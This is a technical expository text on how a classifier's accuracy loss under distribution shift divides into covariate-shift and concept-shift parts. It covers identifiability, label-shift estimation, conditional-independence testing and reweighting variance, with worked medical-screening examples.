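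An analyst who records age sees a covariate loss of ten points. An analyst who does not record it sees the same $p(x)$ as before, while conditional accuracy has dropped from 92.5% to 82.5% at every input. To the second analyst, all ten points are concept shift. Writing $u$ for the unrecorded variable,

$$q(y\mid x) = \sum_u p(y\mid x,u)\,q(u\mid x),$$

so $p(y\mid x)$ can change even though the relationship between the label and the full set of causes has not. Researchers can produce concept shift on purpose in this way, for instance by leaving education out of a dataset.

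A concept part does not by itself show that the process producing the outcome has changed, because it can also reflect variables missing from the data. Social scientists face the same problem in wage and health studies. *Decomposing mental health inequities*, which applies the Oaxaca–Blinder method to ethnic and gender gaps in the United Kingdom, notes that the unexplained component includes the contribution of unobserved factors. Singh and colleagues list omitted predictors as one possible source of change in $p(y\mid x)$, along with measurement error and differences in how each place defines the outcome.

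However, recording more variables does not always shrink the concept part. Federici and colleagues give an example with two input variables where the label has a stable relationship to the first variable alone. Observing both variables can then produce concept shift, and observing only the second can produce even more.

Including a variable that the classifier doesn't use, such as a billing code, can change how the loss is divided. In one example, half of the patients with ambiguous scans are sick at both the source and target hospitals, and the classifier labels all of them sick. Its accuracy on these patients is 50% at both hospitals, so there is no loss to explain. The source hospital attaches a billing code to 90% of the sick patients and 10% of the healthy ones, while the target hospital attaches it to 90% of the sick and 50% of the healthy. The share of patients with the code therefore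 rises from 50% to 70%. At the source, the classifier is right for 90% of patients with the code and 10% of those without it, so changing this share first raises accuracy to $0.7 \times 90 + 0.3 \times 10 = 66\%$. The change in how the code relates to sickness then brings accuracy back to 50%. An analyst who includes the code reports a covariate gain of 16 points and a concept loss of 16 points, although the classifier's accuracy did not change.

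## What cannot be identified even with unlimited data

The divisions so far depend on knowing $P$ and $Q$ fully. Someone monitoring a classifier in use usually has labelled examples from the source but only inputs from the target, because labels cost money or arrive months later. Statisticians call a quantity identified if the observable distributions and the stated assumptions together allow it only one value. Observing a distribution here means having unlimited data from it, so there is no sampling error. Without target labels, neither target accuracy nor the total loss is identified unless one adds an assumption. Even with target labels, parts of the loss can be undefined.

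### Target accuracy without target labels

In the example of the swapped cats and dogs, the swap lowers accuracy from 92.5% to 7.5%. Any estimate computed from labelled source data and unlabelled target pictures is the same with or without the swap, so it must be wrong by at least 42.5 points in one of the two cases.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this. Suppose an analyst knows $p(x,y)$ and $q(x)$ exactly and makes some assumptions about the shift. Target accuracy is then identified for every classifier if and only if the known distributions and the assumptions together leave only one possible $q(y\mid x)$.

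One direction is immediate, because $q(x)$ and $q(y\mid x)$ together give the accuracy of any classifier. For the other, take two classes and suppose that two different labellings, $q_1(y\mid x)$ and $q_2(y\mid x)$, both fit everything the analyst knows. Now build a classifier that, wherever the two differ, picks the class that is more probable under $q_2$ than under $q_1$. At each of those inputs it is right more often if $q_2$ is the truth, and elsewhere it does equally well under both. Its two possible accuracies differ by

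$$\int q(x)\,\big|q_1(1\mid x)-q_2(1\mid x)\big|\,dx,$$

which is above zero although the observable data are identical.

The proposition concerns methods meant to work for any classifier. To find the accuracy of one particular classifier, the analyst needs only the average probability that its chosen class is correct, which can be the same under two different labellings. But unlabelled data do not determine that average either, so the analyst would still need an assumption to know it.

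No single method can therefore estimate accuracy correctly under every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this includes their own method, which sets a threshold on the model's confidence so that the share of source examples above it equals source accuracy. The method then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold. In their experiments on image and text datasets, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. After the swap of cats and dogs, it would still give an estimate of 92.5%.

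The covariate part of the loss can be identified without target labels if $p(x)$ changes first and the source covers the target's inputs. It is then the difference between accuracy on the source and accuracy on the mixed distribution $q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, neither of which depends on target labels. The concept part still requires target labels, and if $p(y\mid x)$ changes first, both parts do.

### One rise in positive tests, three explanations

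In the screening example, the share of positive tests rises from 17% to 45%, and nobody yet knows who is sick. Each row below describes a single change that would produce exactly that rise.

| What changed | Prevalence | Share of the sick who test positive | Share of the healthy who test negative | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing (source) | 10% | 80% | 90% | 89% |
| $p(x)$ only (covariate shift) | 22.5% | 94.1% | 69.3% | 74.9% |
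| Prevalence only (label shift) | 50% | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| False positives only (a contaminated reagent, say) | 10% | 80% | 58.9% | 61% |

The loss could be 14.1, 4 or 28 points, depending on which explanation is correct, and a million more unlabelled test results would not help to choose between them. Without any assumptions, accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, because unlabelled results don't show how many of the positives are sick or how many of the negatives are healthy. Labels for some of the people who tested positive would distinguish covariate shift (a 14.1-point loss) from label shift (a 4-point loss), because 47% of positives are sick under covariate shift and 89% under label shift.

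Weaker assumptions give a range for the accuracy. For example, if $p(y\mid x)$ changed by at most five percentage points at each test result, accuracy must lie within five points of 74.9%.

Garg and colleagues give a similar example with one measured input and two classes with bell-shaped distributions. They state that the covariate shift and label shift assumptions lead to different errors for every classifier, which is too strong because one term in their derivation has the wrong sign. In the two-class example from Moreno-Torres and colleagues, where label shift left accuracy at 98.3%, assuming covariate shift gives the same figure because the classifier is equally accurate on either side of the boundary. The corollary still holds, because it requires only one classifier for which the two assumptions give different errors, and the screening test is such a classifier.

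### Returning several labels instead of one

A classifier that is unsure can return a set of plausible labels. A set containing every label is always right and requires no knowledge of the target. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study sets guaranteed to include the true label with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%, for each class separately. They show that without target labels, sets that meet this guarantee are larger than necessary.

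The proof compares two targets with the same inputs. Suppose that 20% of the X-rays at a hospital are type A and the rest are type B, and that 10% of all patients have pneumonia and a type B X-ray. In the first target, nobody with a type A X-ray has pneumonia, and in the second, everybody with one does. The unlabelled X-rays are the same in both targets, so a rule that uses no target labels must give the same result for both.

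In the second target, 30% of patients have pneumonia, so the sets may omit it for at most 3% of all patients. Even if every omission falls on the 20% of patients with type A X-rays, the sets must still include pneumonia for type A patients who make up 17% of all patients. In the first target, all of those inclusions are useless and add an average of 0.17 labels per patient, which randomised rules cannot reduce.

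This is a worst case, and Han and colleagues say that it does not rule out success under a structured shift. Results varied widely in their experiments, which aimed for 90% coverage, meaning that 90% of prediction sets contain the true label. They compared one threshold for all classes with a separate threshold for each class, both set on source data. On artificially corrupted photographs, separate thresholds raised coverage of the weakest class from 38.7% to 66.9%, while the average set grew from 2.6 labels to 3.6. For a model trained on sketches and used on photographs, coverage of the weakest class rose from 45.6% to 61.7%, but the average set grew from 4.9 labels to 13.9. For an action-recognition model moved to a different dataset and sensor, overall coverage was about 50% either way, and coverage of the weakest class was close to zero. The source thresholds alone were not enough to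 predict which outcome would occur.

### What an assumption adds

Let $w(x,y)=q(x,y)/p(x,y)$ be the weight that would turn a labelled source example into a target one. Averaging it over the source's labels at a given input gives

$$\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

Source data and target inputs determine everything in this equation except the weights. With $K$ classes, each input gives only one equation for $K$ unknown weights, so many different sets of weights fit the data.

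Assuming covariate shift makes the weight identifiable, because the weight at each input is then the same for every class and equals the density ratio. Assuming label shift gives each class the same weight at every input, which leaves only $K$ unknowns in total, with an equation for every distinct input.

The two assumptions therefore differ in whether unlabelled data can contradict them. Within the overlap, any $q(x)$ is compatible with covariate shift, whereas label shift requires $q(x)$ to be a mixture of the source's class distributions. In the screening example, the share of positives under label shift must lie between 10%, if everyone is healthy, and 80%, if everyone is sick. A share of 5% would disprove pure label shift, while a share of 45% is compatible with it but does not confirm it.

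*Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies a broader family of shifts, in which $\log w(x,y)$ is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of chosen features of the input and label. Choi separates three questions: whether the family contains the true shift, whether the target inputs single out one member of the family, and how precisely a finite sample can estimate that member. Software can return an estimate even when the target inputs don't single out one member. For example, if inputs and labels are independent in the source, changing the class frequencies leaves $p(x)$ unchanged. A penalty on large coefficients will then select one of the candidate shifts, but it adds no information about which is true.

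In Choi's simulated regression data, when the assumed family was correct and the inputs were informative, adjusting the predictions for the fitted shift made the prediction sets about 30% shorter and kept coverage near the intended level. When the inputs carried little information about the change in outcomes, the same adjustment could reduce coverage substantially. How to decide from source labels and target inputs alone when to apply the adjustment remains an open problem.

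### Inverting the confusion matrix

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) starts with a pneumonia classifier trained on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. One January, it flags 5% of patients. If pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray and only its frequency has changed, we can work out the new frequency from that 5%.

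The reason is that the classifier's prediction $\hat y$ depends on the true class only through the input. If $p(x\mid y)$ stays fixed, so does $p(\hat y\mid y)$, the share of each class that receives each prediction. These shares form the confusion matrix, which labelled source data provide. The frequencies of the predictions in the target must then satisfy

$$q(\hat y)=\sum_y p(\hat y\mid y)\,q(y).$$

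The equation that gave the screening test's prevalence of 50% is the two-class case. In matrix form it reads

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.45\\0.55\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.1\\0.2&0.9\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}q(\text{sick})\\q(\text{healthy})\end{pmatrix},$$

and inverting the matrix solves it. With more classes the matrix is larger, but the step is the same. Epidemiologists used this estimator as early as 1966, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Their contribution was to prove error bounds and to apply it to inputs such as images, where estimating $p(x\mid y)$ directly would be very hard.

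The method assumes label shift, and also requires that every class in the target occur in the source and that the confusion matrix be invertible. The classifier can be inaccurate or biased, but a test that comes back positive for 30% of the sick and 30% of the healthy can't be used to estimate prevalence, because 30% of its results are positive at every prevalence.

A better classifier can sometimes solve this, but only if the inputs distinguish the classes. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2026) states the requirement as linear independence, which means that no class's input distribution can be a weighted sum of the others'. Suppose the inputs of a third class are distributed as an even mix of those of the first two. Moving 10% of the population from each of the first two classes into the third leaves $p(x)$ unchanged, so no classifier could detect the move.

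When the label shift assumption fails, the method can still return a plausible number. If the shift in the screening example is actually covariate shift, the method estimates a prevalence of 50% instead of 22.5% and overstates accuracy by 10.1 points. If the reagent is contaminated, it estimates 50% when prevalence is still 10%, and overstates accuracy by 24 points. Sometimes the failure is visible because the estimate is impossible. For example, if 5% of results were positive, the estimated prevalence would be about −7%.

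Small violations of the label shift assumption do less harm. Lecestre proves that if some of the target inputs come from an unrelated distribution, the error they add to a maximum likelihood estimate of the class frequencies depends on what fraction of the inputs they make up, not on what they look like. The result holds for any fraction, but an analyst needs some reason to think the fraction is small before concluding that the added error is small.

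### Letting a few inputs shift along with the labels

Prevalence often changes more in some groups than in others. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) shows that target error is still identified if the test's true-positive and false-positive rates stay fixed within each group. To calculate it, one finds each group's prevalence separately and then averages the groups' error rates.

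Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, generalise the idea under the name sparse joint shift. They let the labels and a small set of inputs, $x_I$, change together in any way, and hold fixed the distribution of the remaining inputs given those:

$$q(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,y)=p(x_{\text{rest}}\mid x_I,y).$$

One example is a model that predicts which customers will leave. Two years after its release, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others. Within each state, the customers who leave have the same mix of characteristics as before, and so do those who stay.

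Suppose the screening test is used in two regions of equal size. It detects 80% of sick people in the north and 60% in the south, where a different strain circulates. In both regions, it correctly returns a negative result for 90% of healthy people. In the source, prevalence is 10% in both regions. In the target, 17% of people in the north still test positive, but the share in the south has risen from 15% to 40%. Inverting the confusion matrix within each region gives a prevalence of 10% in the north and 60% in the south, and an overall accuracy of 80.5%. Pooling the regions and assuming ordinary label shift would give an accuracy of 83.8%.

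This calculation assumes that region is the input that shifted. If the analyst knows only that at most $m$ of the $d$ inputs shifted, another set of $m$ inputs might explain the same target data equally well. Chen and colleagues prove that the true shift is the only one that fits the data if, for any such rival set, the inputs outside both sets distinguish the classes, again in the sense of linear independence. If $m$ is at least half of $d$, two sets can cover all the inputs and leave none to distinguish the classes, so the theorem applies only to sparse shifts. With only region and test result as inputs, it doesn't apply unless the analyst already knows which one shifted.

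In *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification*, Tasche (2023) proves a related condition, which requires a confusion matrix to be invertible at each value of the shifted inputs. The matrix cannot be inverted if the shifted inputs carry all the information about the label, because the remaining inputs then have the same distribution in every class, given the shifted ones. He also shows that sparse joint shift does not include every covariate shift, since a change in $p(x)$ that involves many inputs can satisfy the covariate shift assumption but violate the sparse joint shift assumption.

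Unlabelled data can be used to check whether the density ratio depends only on the suspected inputs. Tasche proves that if it does, and the matrices are invertible, sparse joint shift and covariate shift either both hold or both fail. He suggests that an analyst who is sure one of them holds might then prefer covariate shift, which is easier to handle. The data cannot rule out that both fail.

In the two-region example, both fail if the south's extra positives are false alarms from a faulty batch of tests. Accuracy is then 62% in the south and 75.5% overall. The region-by-region method still gives 80.5% overall and wrongly attributes the change to an outbreak in the south.

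### Entropic projection alignment

Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, avoid choosing between covariate and label shift when they estimate accuracy. They assume only that some single classifier would do reasonably well in both source and target. Their method reweights the source examples until chosen averages match those of the target inputs, while keeping the weights as equal as possible. If $\Phi(x)$ lists the quantities to match, the weight of example $i$ is

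$$\lambda_i=\frac{e^{\xi\cdot\Phi(x_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\xi\cdot\Phi(x_j)}},$$

where $\xi$ is the one set of coefficients that makes the averages agree. The weighted error on the source examples is the estimate of target error.

In principle, $\Phi$ should capture every way in which two classifiers of the relevant kind can disagree. Matching only the means is not enough, since inputs at −1 and 1 have the same mean as inputs at −2 and 2. In practice, Amoukou and colleagues sort each input variable and the model's prediction into ten bins and match the share in each bin.

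The weights depend on $x$ alone, so examples with the same input keep the source's mix of labels. In the screening example, positives get 2.65 times their original weight and negatives 0.66 times. The estimate is 74.9%, whichever explanation is true. That figure is correct under covariate shift, 10.1 points too low under label shift and 13.9 points too high if the reagent is contaminated.

Amoukou and colleagues bound the size of such errors. If $\Phi$ captures all the relevant disagreements, the estimate is off by at most

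$$\lambda=\min_f\big[\text{error of }f\text{ on the reweighted source}+\text{error of }f\text{ on the target}\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over the classifiers considered. Under label shift in the screening example, the best choice is to follow the test, which is wrong for 25.1% of the reweighted source and 15% of the target. The bound is therefore about 40 points, for an actual error of 10. Computing it also took the target labels that the method was meant to do without.

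They add that $\lambda$ is zero under covariate or label shift if the family of classifiers can represent the common labelling rule. The screening example has no such rule, because people with the same test result can be sick or healthy. When the inputs determine the label, the two shifts coincide, so the choice between them does not matter.

The method can still work well when the covariate shift assumption fails. Amoukou and colleagues changed both an input and the class frequencies in several tabular datasets. Where error increased most, their estimates of the target error were off by 0.064 on average, compared with 0.222 and 0.235 for two versions of the method Chen and colleagues designed for sparse joint shift. How well the method works on other data depends on how much $p(y\mid x)$ changes there, which cannot be determined from the target inputs.

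### Where labels are not enough

Target labels determine the target accuracy and the total accuracy loss, but not always how much of that loss each shift accounts for. When $p(x)$ is changed first, calculating the covariate part requires the accuracy on $q(x)\,p(y\mid x)$, which depends on the source's $p(y\mid x)$ at every input that the target contains.

In the example with easy and hard groups, suppose that the target hospital also treats children, while the source hospital has never treated any. The analyst has unlimited labelled data from both hospitals.

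| Group | Share of source | Share of target | Source accuracy | Target accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 90% | 40% | 95% | 90% |
| Hard | 10% | 40% | 70% | 50% |
| Children | 0% | 20% | undefined | 60% |

Accuracy is 92.5% in the source and 68% in the target, so the loss is 24.5 points. Accuracy on the mixed distribution is $0.4\times95+0.4\times70+0.2u=66+0.2u$ per cent, where $u$ is the percentage of children the classifier would label correctly under the source's labelling. Any $u$ from 0 to 100 fits the source data.

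| Value chosen for $u$ | Covariate part | Concept part |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 26.5 | −2 |
| 60 | 14.5 | 10 |
| 100 | 6.5 | 18 |

The same data are therefore compatible with either a concept gain of 2 points or a concept loss of 18 points. Setting $u$ to 60 means assuming that the labelling of children did not change, which no source example can confirm.

Chen and Xia raised this problem of missing overlap and state it as a lemma about supports. A distribution's support is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. If the target's support extends beyond the source's, they call the average of $p(y\mid x)$ over target inputs arbitrary, though it can vary only as much as the uncovered region allows. In the example, children are 20% of the target, so each part can vary by 20 points.

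Changing $p(y\mid x)$ first avoids the problem in this example, because it requires the target's labelling only at the source's inputs, all of which also occur in the target. Accuracy on the source's inputs with the target's labelling is 86%, so the concept part is 6.5 points and the covariate part is 18 points. But if the source also had a kind of patient that the target lacks, this order would be undefined too, and so would the average of the two orders.

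Matching supports is not quite enough either. Suppose thermometers in the source record temperature on a continuous scale, while those in the target round to whole degrees. The source's support includes 38 °C, but a reading of exactly 38 has probability zero, so strictly speaking the source does not determine $p(y\mid x)$ there. Assuming that the risk of illness changes smoothly with temperature solves this, because the source has plenty of readings close to 38. The children would require a much stronger assumption, because their nearest neighbours in the source are adults.

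Medical knowledge, or knowledge of what the source hospital's doctors would have done, may give a good answer about how the hospital would have labelled children, but $P$ and $Q$ do not determine that answer. An analyst who wants a concept part that can be determined from the data alone has to measure something else, such as the change in labels within the overlap or between neighbouring inputs.

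## What finite samples can and cannot estimate

Suppose the analyst has labelled examples from both source and target, and the two sets of inputs overlap well. With unlimited data, the analyst could then determine the covariate and concept parts of the loss exactly, after choosing the order in which to apply the two shifts. With a finite sample, the total loss is still easy to estimate, but conditional accuracy at a single input cannot be estimated without further assumptions. The covariate and concept parts fall between these two in difficulty.

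### One label per input

Two patients almost never have exactly the same blood values, and two photographs almost never have the same pixels, so a sample of such inputs contains at most one label for each. If the classifier's conditional accuracy at some input is 70%, that one label shows only whether its prediction was right or wrong. Estimating the 70% to within five points, with 95% confidence, takes about 320 labels, and the analyst has to take them from neighbouring inputs.

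With many features, even an example's nearest neighbours are far from it. If 10,000 examples are spread evenly over the range of one feature, the nearest 320 take up 3.2% of that range. With ten features, a box that holds 320 examples must span 71% of each feature's range. The average accuracy in such a box is a poor estimate of accuracy for patients like the one at its centre.

Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, studied confidence intervals for the probability of a yes-or-no outcome at a new input. She proved that with continuous inputs, intervals that are valid for every possible distribution can't become narrow. If the outcome is "the classifier is right" and its probability is 70% at every input, her bound implies that a 95% interval must be at least 92 percentage points long on average, at any sample size. The interval is this wide even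 though the distribution is simple, because it must also be valid for complicated ones.

Intervals can shrink if the analyst knows how smooth $a(x)$ is. With $d$ features and smoothness $\beta$ (roughly, the number of derivatives), their length falls as $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples. If $\beta$ is 1, meaning accuracy changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance, halving the length takes 8 times as many examples with one feature and 4,096 times as many with ten.

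Repeated inputs also help. Lee and Barber (2021), in *Distribution-free inference for regression*, show that assumption-free intervals can shrink if the number of distinct inputs that make up most of the population is well below $n^2$. As in the birthday problem, this is because the number of pairs of examples grows as $n^2$. If a million inputs are equally common, 10,000 examples contain about 50 pairs with the same input, enough to start checking a model of $a(x)$ even though 99% of the inputs never appear. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, but thirty have about a billion, which is ten times $n^2$ for 10,000 examples. In real data, though, most combinations may be so rare that they hardly matter.

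### Testing whether the labelling changed

An analyst might settle for knowing whether $p(y\mid x)$ changed at all. Pool the two samples and let $t$ record whether each example came from the source or the target. Then

$$p(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\ \text{for all }x\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad y\perp t\mid x.$$

The right-hand side means that label and domain are conditionally independent given the input, so once $x$ is known, also knowing the domain does not help predict $y$. A test of this condition has a level $\alpha$, usually 5%, which is the highest allowed probability of a false alarm (detecting concept shift when there is none). Its power is the probability of detecting concept shift when there is some.

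Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that with continuous inputs no test can have both a guaranteed level and useful power. At every sample size,

$$\sup_{\text{no concept shift}}\Pr(\text{alarm})\le\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad\Pr(\text{alarm})\le\alpha\ \text{ under every concept shift.}$$

One could do equally well by ignoring the data and raising the alarm at random 5% of the time.

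The theorem assumes that chance determines how many examples come from each side, but analysts usually fix the two sample sizes. Lee, Cha and Kim (2024), in *General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing*, proved the same result for fixed sizes. They state it for continuous outcomes, but it also holds for class labels. If we number the classes and add a random fraction between 0 and 1 to each label, the outcome becomes continuous, and rounding down recovers the class. A test that worked for class labels would therefore also work for continuous outcomes, which their result rules out.

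An artificial example with two classes shows where the difficulty comes from. Source and target inputs are spread evenly over the same range, and at every input the classifier is right 80% of the time in the source and 60% in the target, so all 20 percentage points of the loss are concept shift.

In a second world, the range is divided into a huge number of tiny cells, and half of them are chosen at random. In both source and target, the classifier is always right in the chosen cells and always wrong in the others. The chosen cells contain 80% of source inputs but only 60% of target inputs, so accuracy drops by 20 points. The labelling is the same in source and target, so the whole drop is covariate shift. If the cells are so small that no two examples share one, samples from this world look like samples from the first. A test for concept shift that rarely gives a false alarm here will therefore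 rarely detect the real concept shift in the first world.

Unlimited data would eventually reveal the cells, so this problem differs from the non-identification in the previous section. Poor overlap does not cause it, since the density ratio in the second world never exceeds 2.

The analyst has to assume, plausibly, that the risk of disease does not jump up and down with the tenth decimal place of a blood value. This assumption can take several forms. It is unnecessary if the inputs take only a few values, such as easy and hard, because one can compare the labels separately at each value. A test is also possible if the analyst knows the density ratio. Lee and colleagues base one of their methods on a ratio that is well-behaved enough to estimate accurately. They use it to reweight one sample, and then compare the two joint distributions with an ordinary two-sample test.

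The most common assumption is smoothness. Neykov, Balakrishnan and Wasserman (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Conditional Independence Testing*, require the conditional distributions to change gradually with the input. For the label, this means that

$$\sum_y|p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid x')|\le L\,|x-x'|$$

for some constant $L$, and they require the same of the probability that an example comes from the target. Power then returns. With one input, the smallest shift that a test can reliably detect falls as $n^{-2/5}$, where the size of a shift is the distance from the true joint distribution to the nearest one without a concept shift. In one of their simulations, the test raised false alarms about 5% of the time and detected every real dependence once it had 1,000 examples.

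With $d$ inputs, the smallest detectable shift shrinks no faster than $n^{-2/(4+d)}$ in the worst case, where $n$ is the number of examples. Halving it takes nearly 6 times as many examples with one input, and at least 128 times as many with ten. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Wasserstein Conditional Independence Testing* (Neykov, Wasserman and colleagues, 2023) later weakened the smoothness condition enough to allow distributions with repeated values.

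Chen, Hore and Barber (2026), in *Local permutation tests for conditional independence*, analyse a test that relies directly on the assumption. It groups examples with similar inputs into bins, which can be as small as pairs. It then shuffles the labels within each bin many times and counts how often the shuffled data show at least as strong a link between label and domain as the real data. The false-alarm rate is approximately right if the distribution of labels, or the mix of source and target, hardly varies within a bin. This condition is less plausible with a hundred features, because even the closest pairs may be far apart. *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models* (2026) still describes the problem as challenging when there are many features, especially where one of the two samples is sparse.

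### Why two samples from one distribution look far apart

Measuring the change in inputs requires no labels. A popular measure is the optimal transport distance, the smallest average distance that probability mass must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The usual estimate is the smallest average distance within pairs that can be achieved by pairing each source input with a target input.

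This estimate is far too high when there are many features. If two samples of 10,000 points come from the same distribution, with 100 independent standard normal features, the true distance is zero. But a point's nearest neighbor in the other sample is typically about 11 units away, so the estimate is at least about 11. If every feature in one sample then shifts by 0.2, the true distance becomes $0.2\times\sqrt{100}=2$, while the estimate rises by only about 0.2.

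More data does little to reduce the upward bias. Chen and Xia point out that the bias shrinks only as $N^{-1/d}$, so halving it takes about a thousand times as many examples with ten features and about $10^{30}$ times as many with a hundred. *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances* (2018) gives a lower bound of the same order for continuous distributions, so the limit is real for them. Dividing by a standard correction factor would also be unsafe, because *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (2017) shows that for some distributions the rate changes radically as the sample grows.

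Chen and Xia instead estimate the bias from the data. They split the source sample into halves $S'$ and $S''$ and the target sample into $T'$ and $T''$. Writing $W$ for the ordinary estimate, they calculate

$$\Big|\tfrac12W(S',T')^2+\tfrac12W(S'',T'')^2-\tfrac12W(S',S'')^2-\tfrac12W(T',T'')^2\Big|^{1/2}.$$

The distance between two halves of one sample is entirely bias, so subtracting it leaves roughly the true distance. In the example above, this is about $\sqrt{(11^2+2^2)-11^2}=2$. In their simulations with 70 features, the corrected estimate stayed close to the truth for shifts of different sizes. They also prove that it converges, though the guarantee holds only above an unspecified sample size.

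Chen and Xia's measure of concept shift, which compares labels between paired inputs, has a bias that more data cannot remove. Suppose every patient in both source and target has a 50% risk of illness. There is no concept shift, but the labels of two paired patients differ half the time, so the estimate converges to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Chen and Xia prove that the bias is zero when the input fully determines the label, and that otherwise the amount of label noise bounds it.

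### What reweighting costs

An analyst who wants the covariate part can avoid distances altogether and reweight the source examples by the density ratio $w(x)$. Here the obstacle is variance. When a few examples carry most of the weight, the result is about as precise as an average over a much smaller sample. The usual formula for this effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}\approx\frac{n}{E_P[w^2]}.$$

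The denominator $E_P[w^2]$ equals one plus the $\chi^2$-divergence, a measure of how far the target is from the source. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) shows that this divergence governs both how many examples are enough for accurate reweighting and how many are necessary.

For normal distributions one can work it out exactly. Let the source inputs be normal with mean zero, and the target inputs normal with mean $m$, with independent features of variance 1 in both. The density ratio is $w(x)=e^{m\cdot x-|m|^2/2}$, so

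$$E_P[w^2]=e^{-|m|^2}\,E_P[e^{2m\cdot x}]=e^{-|m|^2}\,e^{2|m|^2}=e^{|m|^2},$$

and $n$ examples are worth about $n\,e^{-|m|^2}$. With 100 features that each shift by the same amount, small changes add up quickly:

| Shift in each of 100 features | $\lvert m\rvert^2$ | What 10,000 examples are worth | 95% interval at 70% accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | ±0.9 points |
| 0.1 | 1 | 3,679 | ±1.5 points |
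| 0.2 | 4 | 183 | ±6.6 points |
| 0.3 | 9 | about 1 | uninformative |

A shift of 0.3 standard deviations would be hard to see in a plot of any single feature, but along the direction of $m$ it puts the average target input three standard deviations from the source mean. Only about 13 of the 10,000 source examples lie beyond that point, and they have to represent half of the target. *Importance Sampling* (2015) describes the extreme case, called collapse, in which one example has nearly all the weight. Even 50 effective examples give an interval of ±13 points at 70% accuracy, which is wider than the ten-point covariate loss in the easy-and-hard example.

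The effective sample size is only a guide to precision, which also depends on where the classifier makes its mistakes. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that the effective sample size cannot fully describe performance for any given quantity. In the easy-and-hard example, the weights are 0.56 and 5, so the formula gives 1,000 source examples an effective size of 360. But the estimate of target accuracy is only about as precise as one from 248 examples, because the heavy weights fall on the hard inputs, where the outcomes vary most.

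### Why averages are easier

The parts of an accuracy loss are averages, and an average can be easy to estimate even when the function being averaged is not. *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) notes that, for bounded quantities, the mean squared error of a sample average falls as $1/n$ in any number of dimensions. With 1,000 labelled target examples and an accuracy of 70%, the 95% interval for target accuracy is ±2.8 points, whether the inputs are single blood values or photographs with a million pixels. The same is true of source accuracy, so the total loss is not especially hard to estimate.

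If $p(x)$ changes first, the only other quantity needed is $A_M$, the accuracy on target inputs with source labelling. One can estimate it by reweighting the source examples, or by fitting a model $\hat a(x)$ of conditional accuracy to the source and averaging its predictions over target inputs (a plug-in estimate). Both approaches rely on an auxiliary model, and flexible models usually approach the truth more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$, the rate at which sampling error shrinks. In large samples, the model's error can therefore exceed the sampling error, making an interval that reflects only sampling error too narrow.

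A debiased estimator combines the two approaches. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier is right on source example $i$ and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat w$ be the estimated density ratio. Then

$$\hat A_M=\frac1{n_Q}\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{target}}\hat a(x_j)+\frac1{n_P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{source}}\hat w(x_i)\,[\,c_i-\hat a(x_i)\,].$$

The first term is the plug-in estimate. The second uses source labels to estimate how far off it is. If the analyst fits both models on separate examples, the bias that remains is

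$$\int p(x)\,[\,w(x)-\hat w(x)\,]\,[\,\hat a(x)-a_P(x)\,]\,dx.$$

This is an average of one model's error times the other's, so it vanishes if either model is correct.

In the easy-and-hard example, the true $A_M$ is 82.5%. Suppose the accuracy model gives 75% for hard inputs instead of 70%, and the estimated weights are 4 for hard inputs and 0.67 for easy ones instead of 5 and 0.56. The plug-in and reweighted estimates are both 85%, an error of 2.5 points. The debiased estimate is $85+0.1\times4\times(70-75)=83\%$, an error of 0.5 points.

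This product is why the literature often requires the auxiliary models to converge faster than $n^{-1/4}$. If both do, the product of their errors shrinks faster than $n^{-1/2}$, and in large samples the bias is negligible beside the sampling error. The estimate is then approximately normal around the true value, and its confidence interval shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, so four times as many examples halve its width. One model can converge more slowly if the other converges fast enough to compensate. With 10,000 examples, $n^{-1/4}$ is 0.1. If both models have errors of about that size, the accuracy model is off by about ten points at a typical input, but the bias in the average is only about one point.

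Singh and colleagues use estimators of this kind to divide the loss further among individual variables, under similar conditions. In their simulations, which used sample sizes from 2,000 to 16,000, the debiased 90% intervals came to contain the true value about 90% of the time as the samples grew, while the plug-in intervals did not.

It is less clear how often real problems meet the $n^{-1/4}$ condition. Singh and colleagues say that machine learning methods achieve it in a wide variety of settings. But if one assumes only that $a(x)$ is smooth, the rate $n^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ is faster than $n^{-1/4}$ only when $\beta$ exceeds $d/2$. With 100 features, $a(x)$ would need more than 50 derivatives. The condition is more plausible if accuracy depends on a few features or has some other simple structure that a suitable model can exploit.

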